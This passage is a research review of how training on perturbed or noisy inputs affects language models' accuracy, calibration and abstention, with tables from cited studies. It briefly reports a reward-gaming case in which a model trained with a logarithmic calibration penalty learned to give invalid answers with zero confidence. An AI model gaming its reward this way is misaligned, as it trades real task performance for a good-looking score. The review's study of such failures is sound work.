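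Whether this is a real loss depends on where the articles come from. In this collection, the fake articles had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and the true ones had more commas. If fake news elsewhere has different punctuation, the 98.3% was partly an artefact of the collection. If half the articles had kept their punctuation, the model might have learned to use it when present and to classify articles without it otherwise, but Brom did not test this.

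Picking one of five intents is also easy for a fine-tuned model. The code models discussed earlier lost 1 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy when trained on perturbed data, so the voice-command result may not hold for tasks where a small detail changes the answer.

### Correcting the outputs without retraining

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, correct the model's final scores without changing its earlier layers. Their starting point is that random perturbations scatter a model's outputs and can also shift the average output, so that the effects of many different typos add up instead of cancelling.

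Let $x$ be the list of numbers with which the model represents a prompt just before its last layer, and $M_i(x)$ the score it gives to answer $i$. The average shift is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[M_i(x+\delta) - M_i(x)\bigr],$$

where $\delta$ is the change that a random perturbation makes to the representation. The method subtracts an estimate of this shift from every score:

$$M_i^*(x) = M_i(x) - b_i(x), \qquad b_i(x) = w_i \cdot \psi(x) + \beta_i.$$

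Here $\psi(x)$ is $x$ with a 1 appended, $w_i$ is a list of weights and $\beta_i$ is a constant. To find the weights, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on 100 clean prompts per task and many perturbed versions of each, and recorded how much the scores changed. They then fitted a linear regression, which doesn't require correct answers, to predict this change from the representation of the perturbed prompt.

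A simpler version subtracts the same constant from every input, which can reduce accuracy on clean text. Suppose a model answers "yes" if its score is above zero, and typos lower every score by 1.5. A prompt whose right answer is "yes" scores 1 when clean and −0.5 with typos, so the model gets the misspelt version wrong. Adding 1.5 to every score corrects that answer. But a clean prompt that scored −1, and was correctly answered "no", now scores 0.5, so the model wrongly answers "yes". For Llama-3.1-8B on a task about consistent stories, the constant version raised accuracy on reformatted prompts by 11.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points. In 16 of 23 combinations of model, task and kind of perturbation, the search found no suitable constant.

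The version that depends on the input did better, but still usually cost clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested format changes, such as "Sentence [I]-" for "Sentence 1:", and text changes, which included typos, invisible characters and markup. The figures below are averages over tasks, as percentages of the original model's clean accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen-3-8B |
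|---|---|---|---|
| Format changes: loss before correction | 26.2% | 16.7% | 17.9% |
| Format changes: clean accuracy after correction | −4.9% (−10.9 to −2.3) | −3.7% (−10.4 to −0.2) | −2.9% (−7.1 to −0.6) |
| Text changes: loss before correction | 21.3% | 26.9% | 2.8% |
| Text changes: clean accuracy after correction | −16.4% (−33.7 to −5.1) | −12.8% (−20.8 to −4.9) | −1.1% (−1.7 to 0.0) |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points for format changes and 1.0 to 13.4 points for text changes. Qwen's small loss on text changes comes from only three tasks, in which the perturbations had done little damage, leaving little to correct. The large losses of Llama and Olmo come mostly from the same two tasks, a multiple-choice quiz and a task of sorting sentences by type of stereotype. Llama lost 36.3 and 27.8 points on these. Each task had only 70 test prompts, so a single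 answer changes clean accuracy by about 1.4 points.

The main results also depend on the choice of tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which the model reached at least 70% clean accuracy and lost more than 1% to perturbation. For format changes, they also report Llama's results on 18 tasks that did not pass this filter. On those tasks, the correction lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points on average and accuracy on reformatted prompts by 1.4, mostly because it failed badly on one task. On the six selected tasks, it raised accuracy on reformatted prompts by about 14 points. The main results therefore describe cases where a correction was most needed, and applying it everywhere could lower clean accuracy without any benefit.

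### The penalty on clean features

To control the loss on clean prompts, Zhou and colleagues add a third term to the regression:

$$\min_W\; \lVert \Psi W - F\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert \Psi_c W\rVert^2.$$

The rows of $\Psi$ represent the perturbed prompts, $F$ holds the observed shifts in their scores, and $W$ holds the weights for all answers. The term with $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The rows of $\Psi_c$ represent clean prompts, so the last term penalises any correction the weights make to them. A larger $\alpha$ should protect clean accuracy but reduce accuracy on perturbed prompts.

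The penalty has the same effect as adding the clean prompts to the regression with a target shift of zero and a weight of $\alpha$. Without the penalty, the regression has no examples where the right correction is zero. The penalty therefore works much like the clean half of Brom's training set, except that it does not cover the constant $\beta_i$, which can still shift clean scores.

Zhou and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from −0.1 to 0.1 with Qwen on four tasks. On one story-completion task, the correction alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.05 removed this loss and left the gain on reformatted prompts at 29.3 points. On the consistent-stories task, positive values left a clean loss of 2.8 points, while a negative value, which rewards corrections to clean prompts, removed the loss. On another task, clean accuracy fell by 33.3 points at $\alpha = -0.01$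 but rose by 10 at −0.05. With only 30 test prompts per task, these results don't show that $\alpha$ gives smooth control.

The values of $\alpha$ may have been too small. With 100 training prompts and about 100 perturbed versions of each, the regression has around 10,000 perturbed examples. If each clean prompt enters the penalty once, $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the clean prompts a combined weight of about a thousandth of that of the perturbed ones. Weighting the two equally, as in Brom's half-and-half training set, would need an $\alpha$ of about 100.

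### Why the two results differ

The two methods differ in their use of labels as well as in their share of clean examples. Laya's training penalised wrong answers on clean commands. The regression is trained only to predict shifts in the scores, and its loss does not measure whether a correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. A small error in the correction can do this when two answers have nearly equal scores.

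The methods also differ in how much of the model can adapt. Brom updated the whole network, which can learn to treat a misspelt word like the correct one while handling clean text largely as before. Zhou and colleagues' correction is a single linear function at the end of the model. It can leave the output on clean prompts unchanged only if a linear function of the representation can separate them from perturbed ones.

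Zhou and colleagues also trained LoRA matrices on labelled clean and perturbed prompts, and found this effective when labels are available. But they cite a 2025 comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues in which LoRA did not consistently improve robustness across 52 tasks, even with varied prompts in training. Labels and clean examples may therefore help but not be enough.

The effect of noise training on clean accuracy may depend as much on the model's original sensitivity to noise as on the training method. Laya lost 3.4 points to noise in Portuguese, while the larger models lost 17% to 27% of their clean accuracy in five of the six rows of results. A model that needs less correction may change less on clean text. Neither study varied these two factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

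## How training for perturbed inputs makes a model underconfident on clean ones

Training on perturbed inputs can lower a model's confidence on clean text even if its answers on that text stay the same. This can happen because the model can't distinguish clean text from noisy text and gives both the same confidence, or because the training loss favors spreading probability more evenly.

### One confidence for two kinds of text

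Suppose a share $\pi$ of the training inputs is noisy, and the model answers a share $A_c$ of the clean inputs and $A_n$ of the noisy ones correctly. If it can't tell the two apart, it has to give both the same confidence $c$. When each answer counts simply as right or wrong, the average log loss, the usual training loss, is

$$-A\log c-(1-A)\log(1-c), \qquad A=(1-\pi)A_c+\pi A_n.$$

This is smallest at $c=A$, so training pushes confidence towards the average accuracy on the mixture. The signed gaps are then

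$$\text{clean: } -\pi(A_c-A_n), \qquad \text{noisy: } (1-\pi)(A_c-A_n).$$

If a model is 90% accurate on clean text and 70% accurate on noisy text, and half of its inputs are noisy, its confidence settles at 80%. That is 10 points too low on clean text and 10 points too high on noisy text. ECE on the mixture is still zero, because the model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right.

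The errors stop cancelling when noise is rarer in use than in training. If a share $\rho$ of real inputs is noisy, the overall gap is $(\rho-\pi)(A_c-A_n)$. The table keeps the same two accuracies and assumes that 5% of real inputs are noisy:

| Noisy share in training | Confidence | Gap on clean text | Gap on noisy text | Overall gap in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | −1 point | +19 points | 0 |
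| 50% | 80% | −10 points | +10 points | −9 points |
| 100% | 70% | −20 points | 0 | −19 points |

Matching the training mixture to real use removes the overall gap, but it leaves the model 19 points overconfident on noisy text, the problem robust calibration training is meant to correct. No choice of $\pi$ calibrates the model on both clean and noisy text if the model can't tell them apart.

If the model can detect noise, the underconfidence on clean text disappears, because the model can report 90% on clean text and 70% on noisy text, whatever the mixture. Partial detection also helps. Suppose half of the inputs are noisy, and the model detects four fifths of the noisy ones without misclassifying any clean ones. The inputs that look clean are then five parts clean to one part noisy, their average accuracy is 86.7%, and the gap on clean text shrinks from 10 points to 3.3. The actual gap would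 probably be smaller, since noise that the model misses is likely to be mild and to cause fewer errors.

Learning to distinguish clean inputs from perturbed ones lowers the loss only slightly. On the half-and-half mixture, reporting 80% on everything gives a Brier score of 0.16, while reporting 90% on clean inputs and 70% on perturbed ones gives 0.15. Training could easily fail to achieve this small gain if the noise is hard to recognise.

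Some perturbations are harder for a model to detect than others. A typo is visible in the text, but a fluent paraphrase or a well-chosen synonym looks like something another writer might have written. The averaging effect should therefore be stronger for paraphrases and word substitutions than for typos, provided that they lower accuracy as much as typos do.

The gap also depends on how much the noise still lowers accuracy after training. Brom's voice-command model, trained with noise in half of its examples, was about 2 points less accurate on noisy Portuguese than on clean. Even if it could not distinguish noisy text from clean, averaging its confidence over the two would make it only about 1 point underconfident on clean text. The typos in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems lowered accuracy by 26.6 points. If half of the training problems were misspelt, training that corrected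 only the model's confidence could make it up to 13 points underconfident on clean problems.

### Whether trained models show the effect

Image classifiers show it clearly in some cases. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared ordinary networks with networks trained on worst-case perturbations. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary network had an ECE of 3.1% and the robust one 20.7%. Another of their experiments shows the direction of this error. They altered the images slightly so that the network became more confident without changing any answer:

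| | ECE on unaltered images | ECE after raising confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-case training | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.7% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, worst-case training | 9.0% | 0.9% |

Raising confidence improved the robust networks but made the ordinary ones worse, so the robust networks must have been largely underconfident on clean images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it removed nine tenths of the robust network's error. This fits the last row of the earlier table, because worst-case training for images often uses only perturbed images.

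In one comparison on text, training for perturbed inputs made models slightly more overconfident on clean text rather than underconfident. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT, on short sentences from film reviews. The ordinary version had 89.0% accuracy and 97.1% mean confidence on clean text, so it was overconfident by 8.1 points. A version trained on worst-case shifts of the word vectors had 88.2% accuracy and 97.6% confidence, a gap of 9.3 points. A third, trained on worst-case mixtures of synonyms, had 87.8% accuracy and 97.5% confidence, a gap of 9.7 points.

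The derivation allows for this, because confidence during training depends on accuracy on the training examples. A large pretrained model can learn a small set of sentences and their perturbed versions almost perfectly. Accuracy on both is then close to 100% during training, so averaging the two barely lowers confidence, and the model remains overconfident on new text. Raina and colleagues do not report training accuracy, so this explanation is only probable. The perturbations may also have been too mild, since accuracy under one word-substitution attack rose only from 20.4% to between 23.5% and 26.7%.

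Averaging should therefore matter most when a model keeps getting perturbed training examples wrong. This is common for image networks under strong attack, and may also happen with language models trained on a very large number of examples, each seen only once.

### Losses that reward flat outputs

Confidence can also fall when the training loss includes a penalty for changing the output under perturbation. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the first 95% on a clean question and 75% on a misspelt version. It can reduce this 20-point change by learning to recognise the misspelt word, or by averaging every output with 50%. Averaging lowers the figure to 72.5% on the clean question and 62.5% on the misspelt one. The change shrinks to 10 points, but the model handles the misspelling no better than before.

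The objective of Hiremath and Hiremath's robust calibration method, Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment, has several terms that bear on this:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(y\mid x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot\mid x')\bigr)\bigr] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[S(x)-\lambda H(x)\bigr]_+ .$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss on clean examples. It pulls the model towards confidence that fits clean text, and it does not cause averaging because it includes no perturbed examples. The other terms pull against it with a strength set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

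The second term penalises the divergence $D$ between the output on the clean input $x$ and on a perturbed version $x'$. The bar means training treats the perturbed output as a fixed target. Hiremath and Hiremath say this stops the model from collapsing to a uniform output and makes it match its output on the reference input. But as they write the formula and the algorithm, the clean output moves towards the perturbed one. If typos make the model less sure, this term directly lowers its confidence on clean text. Fixing the clean output and moving the perturbed one would avoid this.

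The third term is the one-sided penalty, which applies when the average change under perturbation, $S$, exceeds $\lambda$ times the entropy $H$. A flatter output reduces the penalty by both lowering $S$ and raising $H$. The penalty stops once the entropy reaches $S/\lambda$, so it does not push uncertainty up without limit, but it also does not correct a model that is already too unsure.

In one of Hiremath and Hiremath's examples, the ordinary model was asked for the capital of France and had a sensitivity of 0.34, an entropy of 0.02 and a confidence of 98%. After training, sensitivity fell to 0.11 and entropy rose to 0.14. They define confidence as one minus the entropy divided by its maximum. If the entropies in the example are already divided by the maximum, which is consistent with the ordinary model's figures, confidence in the correct answer fell from 98% to 86%. Hiremath and Hiremath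 call the higher uncertainty appropriate, but it is underconfidence if the model nearly always gets questions this easy right.

Their "entropy–stability" lemma describes the same trade in general. It replaces each output $p$ over $K$ possible answers with

$$p'_y=(1-\gamma)\,p_y+\frac{\gamma}{K},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of probability spread evenly. The lemma states that the flatter model is less sensitive to perturbations but also less accurate. The claim about sensitivity is correct. The proof says the divergence shrinks by a factor of at least $(1-\gamma)^2$, which can fail with three or more answers, but convexity guarantees a factor of $1-\gamma$, and that is enough.

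The claim about accuracy does not hold. Adding the same amount to every answer leaves the most probable answer on top, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. The proof reaches a different conclusion because it defines risk under the model's own output distribution instead of the true answers. With right-or-wrong scoring, that risk is one minus the model's confidence. The lemma therefore proves that a model can become more stable by becoming less confident, which is a result about underconfidence.

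### The reported results for language models

Hiremath and Hiremath report the following accuracy and ECE for three tasks. Temperature scaling is the single-number adjustment that Brom used, and it leaves the model's answers unchanged.

| Method | Question answering: accuracy / ECE | Sentence inference: accuracy / ECE | Topic classification: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2% / 14.2% | 81.1% / 10.9% | 88.3% / 8.8% |
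| Worst-case training | 73.1% / 15.7% | 80.3% / 12.8% | 87.1% / 10.3% |
| Ordinary training, then temperature scaling | 74.2% / 7.1% | 81.1% / 5.6% | 88.3% / 4.4% |
| Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment | 74.8% / 5.8% | 81.6% / 4.1% | 88.7% / 3.1% |

Worst-case training lowered accuracy by about 1 point and raised ECE by 1.5 to 1.9 points. The new method improved both on every task, and on question answering it also raised accuracy under perturbation from 61.8% to 73.1%. Taken at face value, these results are the most direct evidence that robust calibration training need not reduce clean accuracy. But temperature scaling alone achieved 77% to 85% of the improvement in ECE, so most of it does not require robust training.

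On question answering, removing the entropy term raised ECE from 5.8% to 7.9%, and removing the consistency term raised it to 6.3%. Either term alone therefore gave most of the calibration benefit. The kind of perturbation mattered more for clean accuracy, which fell to 73.9% after training only on searched-for perturbations and was 74.5% after training only on paraphrases.

The paper discloses too little to check these figures. It names no model or dataset, and describes one dataset only as "a standard open-domain QA benchmark". It also omits the number of test items and training runs, and any interval around the results. If the question-answering test had 1,000 items, a gain of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report mean confidence or specify whether ECE was measured on clean or perturbed text, so a model with a lower ECE could still be underconfident on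 clean inputs.

The theory doesn't fill this gap. Its main theorem is meant to show that a low alignment score limits the worst-case risk, but the proof replaces the largest change under perturbation with the average change and subtracts a larger entropy term than the preceding step allows. Both steps lower the claimed upper bound, so the true risk can exceed it. Hiremath and Hiremath also attribute a loss of accuracy at high $\lambda$ to the entropy term becoming too strong, but in their formula a higher $\lambda$ lowers the entropy that the term requires.

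### When low confidence looks like robustness

Very low confidence can also make a model appear robust when it isn't, as Raina and colleagues showed with their film-review models. They divided the ordinary model's scores by a very large number, which lowered its confidence on clean sentences to 50.00007%, just above the 50% minimum for two classes. The order of the scores did not change, so the model gave the same answers as before.

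Even so, some attacks became less effective. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 32.2% under an attack that alters characters, and from 20.4% to 25.2% under one that replaces words. Such attacks try many small changes and keep those that lower the model's confidence most. When all confidences lie within a tiny fraction of a point of one another, they are hardly any help in identifying useful changes. The harmful versions of each sentence still exist, but the search is less likely to find them.

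An attacker can get around this by rescaling the scores before searching and then using the altered sentences on the original model. With the best rescaling, accuracy fell back to 22.0% under the character attack and 20.9% under the word attack, so nearly all of the apparent robustness had come from the failed search.

Extreme overconfidence created a much larger illusion of robustness than low confidence did. When the researchers pushed confidence close to 100%, accuracy under the character attack rose to 65.6%, but it fell to about 21% after they rescaled the scores. Low confidence is therefore the smaller problem, and a model that reports 80% confidence where 90% would be right should not hide much from an attacker. But a consistency or entropy penalty that strongly flattens the output could seem to work because it hides information from the attacker. A study that reports better accuracy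 under attack should repeat the attack with rescaled scores.

Softening the outputs during training, by contrast, produced a real gain in robustness. Raina and colleagues divided the scores by 200 while training, and the model compensated by pushing the two classes' scores further apart. After rescaling, accuracy under the word attack was still 31.5%, compared with 21.4% for the same method without the softening. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

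### Training on attacks against confidence

An attack can change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Training on such attacks is similar to robust calibration training, but the main experiments use image models.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images so that a network became as unsure as possible where it was right and as sure as possible where it was wrong. They then trained networks on images altered to raise or lower confidence, and compared them with ordinary worst-case training, which uses images altered to cause wrong answers. The results for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, were as follows:

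| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE under confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50, worst-case training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50, training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Vision Transformer, no defence | 93.5% | 6.4% | 61.6% |
| Vision Transformer, worst-case training | 88.6% | 6.6% | 51.9% |
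| Vision Transformer, training on confidence attacks | 92.2% | 2.6% | 53.7% |

Training on confidence attacks lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points, while worst-case training lowered it by 4.9 to 9.1. The drop was probably smaller because confidence attacks leave the network's answers unchanged, so training on them puts less pressure on the network to change how it classifies. Training on confidence attacks also protected confidence less well, so part of the difference may reflect weaker robustness.

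ECE on clean inputs did not rise much in any of these networks, and it fell in three of the four trained ones. So worst-case training does not always produce the large underconfidence that Emde and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and datasets.

Emde and colleagues' own method, adversarial calibration training, searches for the perturbation that damages calibration most and then trains on the perturbed image with its correct label:

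$$\min_\theta\; \ell\bigl(f_\theta(x+\gamma^*),y\bigr), \qquad \gamma^*=\arg\max_{\|\gamma\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\gamma),y\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $\gamma$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is either the Brier score or an estimate of the worst possible ECE. Unlike the one-sided entropy penalty, this search covers both overconfidence and underconfidence. If a perturbation makes the network needlessly unsure of a correct answer, training on that case raises its confidence.

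They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks that had already had worst-case training, and evaluated them using guarantees rather than particular attacks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation up to a given size. Certified calibration error is an estimate of the highest ECE that such perturbations could cause. Among networks of similar certified accuracy, the best certified calibration error fell from 49.3% to 41.3% for perturbations up to size 0.5, and from 56.4% to 47.1% for those up to size 1.0. In some cases certified accuracy also rose, by up to 1.5 points.

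The gain was less than 1 point for the smallest perturbations, which are closest to clean images, and only 1 to 2 points on ImageNet. The comparison also favours the new method, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings for each starting network. However, they report that further worst-case training could not match the new method's calibration. The results suggest that adding a confidence target to an already robust network reduces accuracy only slightly further. They do not show how much accuracy the whole process loses compared with an ordinary network, or whether it eliminates underconfidence on clean images.

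Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, target underconfidence alone. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that leaves the answer right but makes confidence as low as possible. In one example, a network recognised a Samoyed dog with 40.1% confidence, and an almost invisible change lowered this to 2.3% without changing the answer. The search minimises

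$$\ell(p,y)+\lambda\,\ell(p,\text{uniform}),$$

which rewards both the correct answer and an even spread of probability. With ten classes and $\lambda=5$, the best solution gives the correct class 25% and each of the others about 8.3%. Inverse adversarial training then uses these images with their correct labels, which teaches the network to remain confident near them.

In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, worst-case training made the network more robust but somewhat less confident, and a method that also penalised confidence on perturbed images made it underconfident. Combining worst-case and inverse training gave about the same robustness as worst-case training alone, with better calibration under the inverse attack. This supports the idea that a training method needs something to counter underconfidence. The evidence is thin, however. The paper gives most results only as curves, its two main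 comparison tables are empty, and the formula for its signed calibration score contradicts its description of which sign means overconfidence.

### Calibration training without perturbations

Two methods for language models train for calibration on ordinary inputs only, which helps separate the cost of that goal from the cost of perturbations. The first is RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states its confidence $q$ in words, and receives the reward

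$$R = a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $q=p$, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model can't gain by choosing a worse answer that is easier to be calibrated about.

Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one can create that incentive. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of about −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a reward of 0. The wrong answer is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this in a toy prediction task where success was unlikely. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it an ECE of 0 and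 an accuracy of 0. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 2%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the squared penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1, the reward for a correct answer.

On real tasks, *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that RLCR improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

The second method, by Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, adds a calibration term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. They tested it with Qwen3-4B and averaged five random splits of the data:

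| Dataset | DPO: accuracy / ECE | DPO with CATTO: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 65.4% / 19.4% | 64.1% / 15.1% |
| SNLI | 75.4% / 26.7% | 78.5% / 19.1% |
| ANLI | 72.0% / 24.7% | 72.5% / 22.5% |
| TLDR | 63.9% / 28.5% | 64.3% / 26.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% / 25.9% | 73.1% / 23.3% |

ECE fell by 2.2 to 7.6 points. Accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +3.2 points and rose by about half a point on average. When the training and test datasets differed, ECE also fell in all five cases, and accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +1.9 points.

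The calibration is still poor, with an ECE of at least 15% everywhere. The form of the loss may be one reason. For an estimated probability $z$ that the model is right, it penalises confidence $c$ by

$$z(1-c)+(1-z)c.$$

For a fixed $z$, the loss is linear in $c$, so its minimum lies at an extreme. If $z$ is 0.6, the loss is lowest at 100% confidence, not 60%. Only a curved penalty such as the Brier score matches confidence to the probability of being right, although Parikh and colleagues present this loss as doing so.

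RLCR and CATTO show that training for calibration does not in itself have to reduce accuracy. They don't show that it would remain harmless if the training included perturbed inputs. Suppose half of RLCR's training questions were noisy, the model could not recognise the noise, and its accuracy was 90% on clean questions and 70% on noisy ones. The best confidence to state would again be 80%. The squared penalty calibrates a model on the inputs it trains on, so the model would be calibrated across the mixture but underconfident on clean text.

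## When lower confidence turns into needless abstention

Underconfidence does little harm until a system acts on it. The usual way to act on confidence is a threshold $\tau$: the system answers if the model's confidence $c$ is at least $\tau$, and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

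$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=P(c\ge\tau),\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=P(\text{wrong}\mid c\ge\tau).$$

Neither coverage nor risk is very informative alone. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has lower risk, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. A fair comparison therefore holds either coverage or risk fixed.

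Some thresholds come from a cost calculation. If a wrong answer costs as much as 20 human reviews, the system should answer whenever the chance of being right is above $1-1/20$, or 95%. Brom proves that this rule has the lowest expected cost if the model is calibrated. Other thresholds come from trying several values on labelled data and keeping the lowest one at which enough of the answers are right. Underconfidence does much more harm to the cost-based method, because it treats the model's confidence as the actual chance of being right, while the data-based method uses only the order in which confidence ranks the items.

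### How a small shift can stop all answers

Suppose 70% of inputs are easy and 30% are hard, and a model trains on an equal mixture of clean and noisy inputs that it can't tell apart. As explained earlier, its confidence in each group then settles at the average of its clean and noisy accuracy:

| | Easy items (70%) | Hard items (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean text | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy on noisy text | 90% | 50% |
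| Confidence after training on the mixture | 94% | 65% |

A model calibrated on clean text assigns 98% confidence to its answers on the easy items. With a threshold of 95%, the system answers all of them, for a coverage of 70% and a risk of 2%. After training on the mixture, the model's confidence on these items is 94%, and the system answers nothing. For every 1,000 clean inputs, it now withholds 686 right answers to avoid 14 wrong ones. If a wrong answer counts as much as 20 reviews, the total rises from 580 reviews (300 for the hard items and 280 for the 14 errors) to 1,000.

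The shift reduces coverage so much because all the easy items were just above the threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the same 4-point drop would have changed nothing. Lost coverage depends on how many items fall below the threshold, so average underconfidence predicts it poorly.

Choosing the threshold again on clean labelled data solves the problem. Any value above 65% and up to 94% separates the two groups, and the system again answers 70% of clean inputs with a risk of 2%. In Brom's experiments, rescaling confidence also made almost no difference once the threshold was chosen from data. With a target of 99% accuracy, the fine-tuned voice-command model Laya answered 883 of every 1,000 commands after temperature scaling and 882 without it. However, with more than two options, temperature scaling can change how items rank by confidence as well as the scale. For another version of Laya, temperature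 scaling raised the number of answers from 180 to 277 per 1,000.

Changing the confidence threshold can't fix a worse ranking of inputs, and training on a mixture of clean and noisy text can worsen the ranking if noise harms some inputs much more than others. Suppose half of all inputs are short commands, which the model gets right 98% of the time when clean but only 60% when noisy, because one typo can destroy the only informative word. The other half are longer commands, with accuracies of 90% and 86%. After training on an equal mixture, the model's confidence is 79% on short commands and 88% on long ones, although it is more accurate on short commands when the text is clean. Before this training, a system could answer only the short commands on clean text and be right 98% of the time. Now it is right 90% of the time if it answers only the commands with higher confidence, which are the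 long ones, and 94% if it answers everything, so no threshold reaches 95% accuracy.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Training can lower AUROC even without noise. Zhang and colleagues trained three language models to answer factual questions more accurately, which raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence measures based on the model's own outputs often became much worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. A study of robust calibration training should therefore report AUROC on clean text before and after training, since ECE can't show whether a new threshold would restore coverage.

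Choosing a new threshold also requires enough labelled data. Brom found that the obvious method, keeping the lowest threshold that meets the accuracy target in the sample, did not reliably meet the target in 147 of 190 evaluations. When sample accuracy is just above the target, true accuracy is often just below it. A safer rule requires a lower bound on accuracy to clear the target. For a 95% target, this takes at least 58 answered examples even if all of them are right, and for 99% it takes 298. The safer rule met the target in nearly all the evaluations, but it answered an average of 51 to 165 fewer items per 1,000, depending on the model.

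### When noisy text justifies more abstention

Restoring coverage on clean text also brings back the risk on noisy text. In the two-group example, the new threshold lets the system answer noisy easy items, on which it is right only 90% of the time. If a share $\rho$ of the inputs is noisy, accuracy among the answered items is

$$98\%-\rho\times 8\text{ points}.$$

Overall accuracy stays at or above 95% as long as no more than 37.5% of inputs are noisy. When 5% are noisy, accuracy is 97.6%, so declining every question was needless. When 50% are noisy, as in the training mixture, accuracy is 94%, and a system that must be right 95% of the time has good reason to decline.

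Brom measured how often thresholds set on clean text fail under ordinary typing noise. The test used thresholds chosen from 1,000 random samples of clean voice commands, so that at least 95% of the answers should be right, and applied them to commands in 12 noisy conditions. These had typos alone or mixed with other changes, in Portuguese and English. For Laya, fine-tuned on clean commands, the 95% guarantee failed in 11 of the 12 conditions, where 95% to 100% of the thresholds let through too many errors. For Jev, a commercial model available only through an API, it failed in 9 conditions, where 13% to 81% of the thresholds let through too many errors.

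The fine-tuned Laya was right on 97.3% of clean commands without abstaining, so a threshold set for 95% accuracy accepted almost all of them. Typos in 10% of words reduced accuracy by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3-point margin. An accuracy guarantee can fail even when the loss in overall accuracy is too small to detect. On news headlines, typos lowered Jev's accuracy by half a point, with an interval that includes zero, yet 20% of the thresholds set for 95% accuracy failed.

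Neither model had robust calibration training, so these failures show the problem such training should solve. A model that became less confident on noisy commands would answer fewer of them, and some of those abstentions would be warranted.

The warranted amount depends on how well confidence ranks the errors. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy if it answers everything, $\alpha$ the target, and $g$ the share of withheld answers that are wrong. To reach the target, the system must withhold a share

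$$w=\frac{\alpha-A}{g-(1-\alpha)}.$$

Under the noise just described, Laya's accuracy was 93.9%. If every withheld answer were wrong, withholding 1.2% of answers would raise accuracy on the rest to 95%. If only a quarter of the withheld answers were wrong, the system would have to withhold 5.5%. Most of those abstentions would be needless in the narrow sense that the model had the right answer, but no other confidence threshold would avoid them and still reach 95%. The abstention attributable to robust training is therefore the amount beyond what the loss of accuracy requires, given the best available ranking of answers by confidence.

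Most withheld answers are right even when a confidence threshold works well. On 1,000 clean Portuguese commands, Jev made 53 errors. Withholding the least confident 10% of its answers removed 32 of those errors, along with 68 right answers. The fine-tuned Laya made 27 errors, and the same step removed 19 of them and 81 right answers. Lowering Laya's coverage from 90% to 80% withheld about 25 more answers for each additional error avoided. Withholding a few more percent of answers can therefore help very little once the least confident ones are already withheld.

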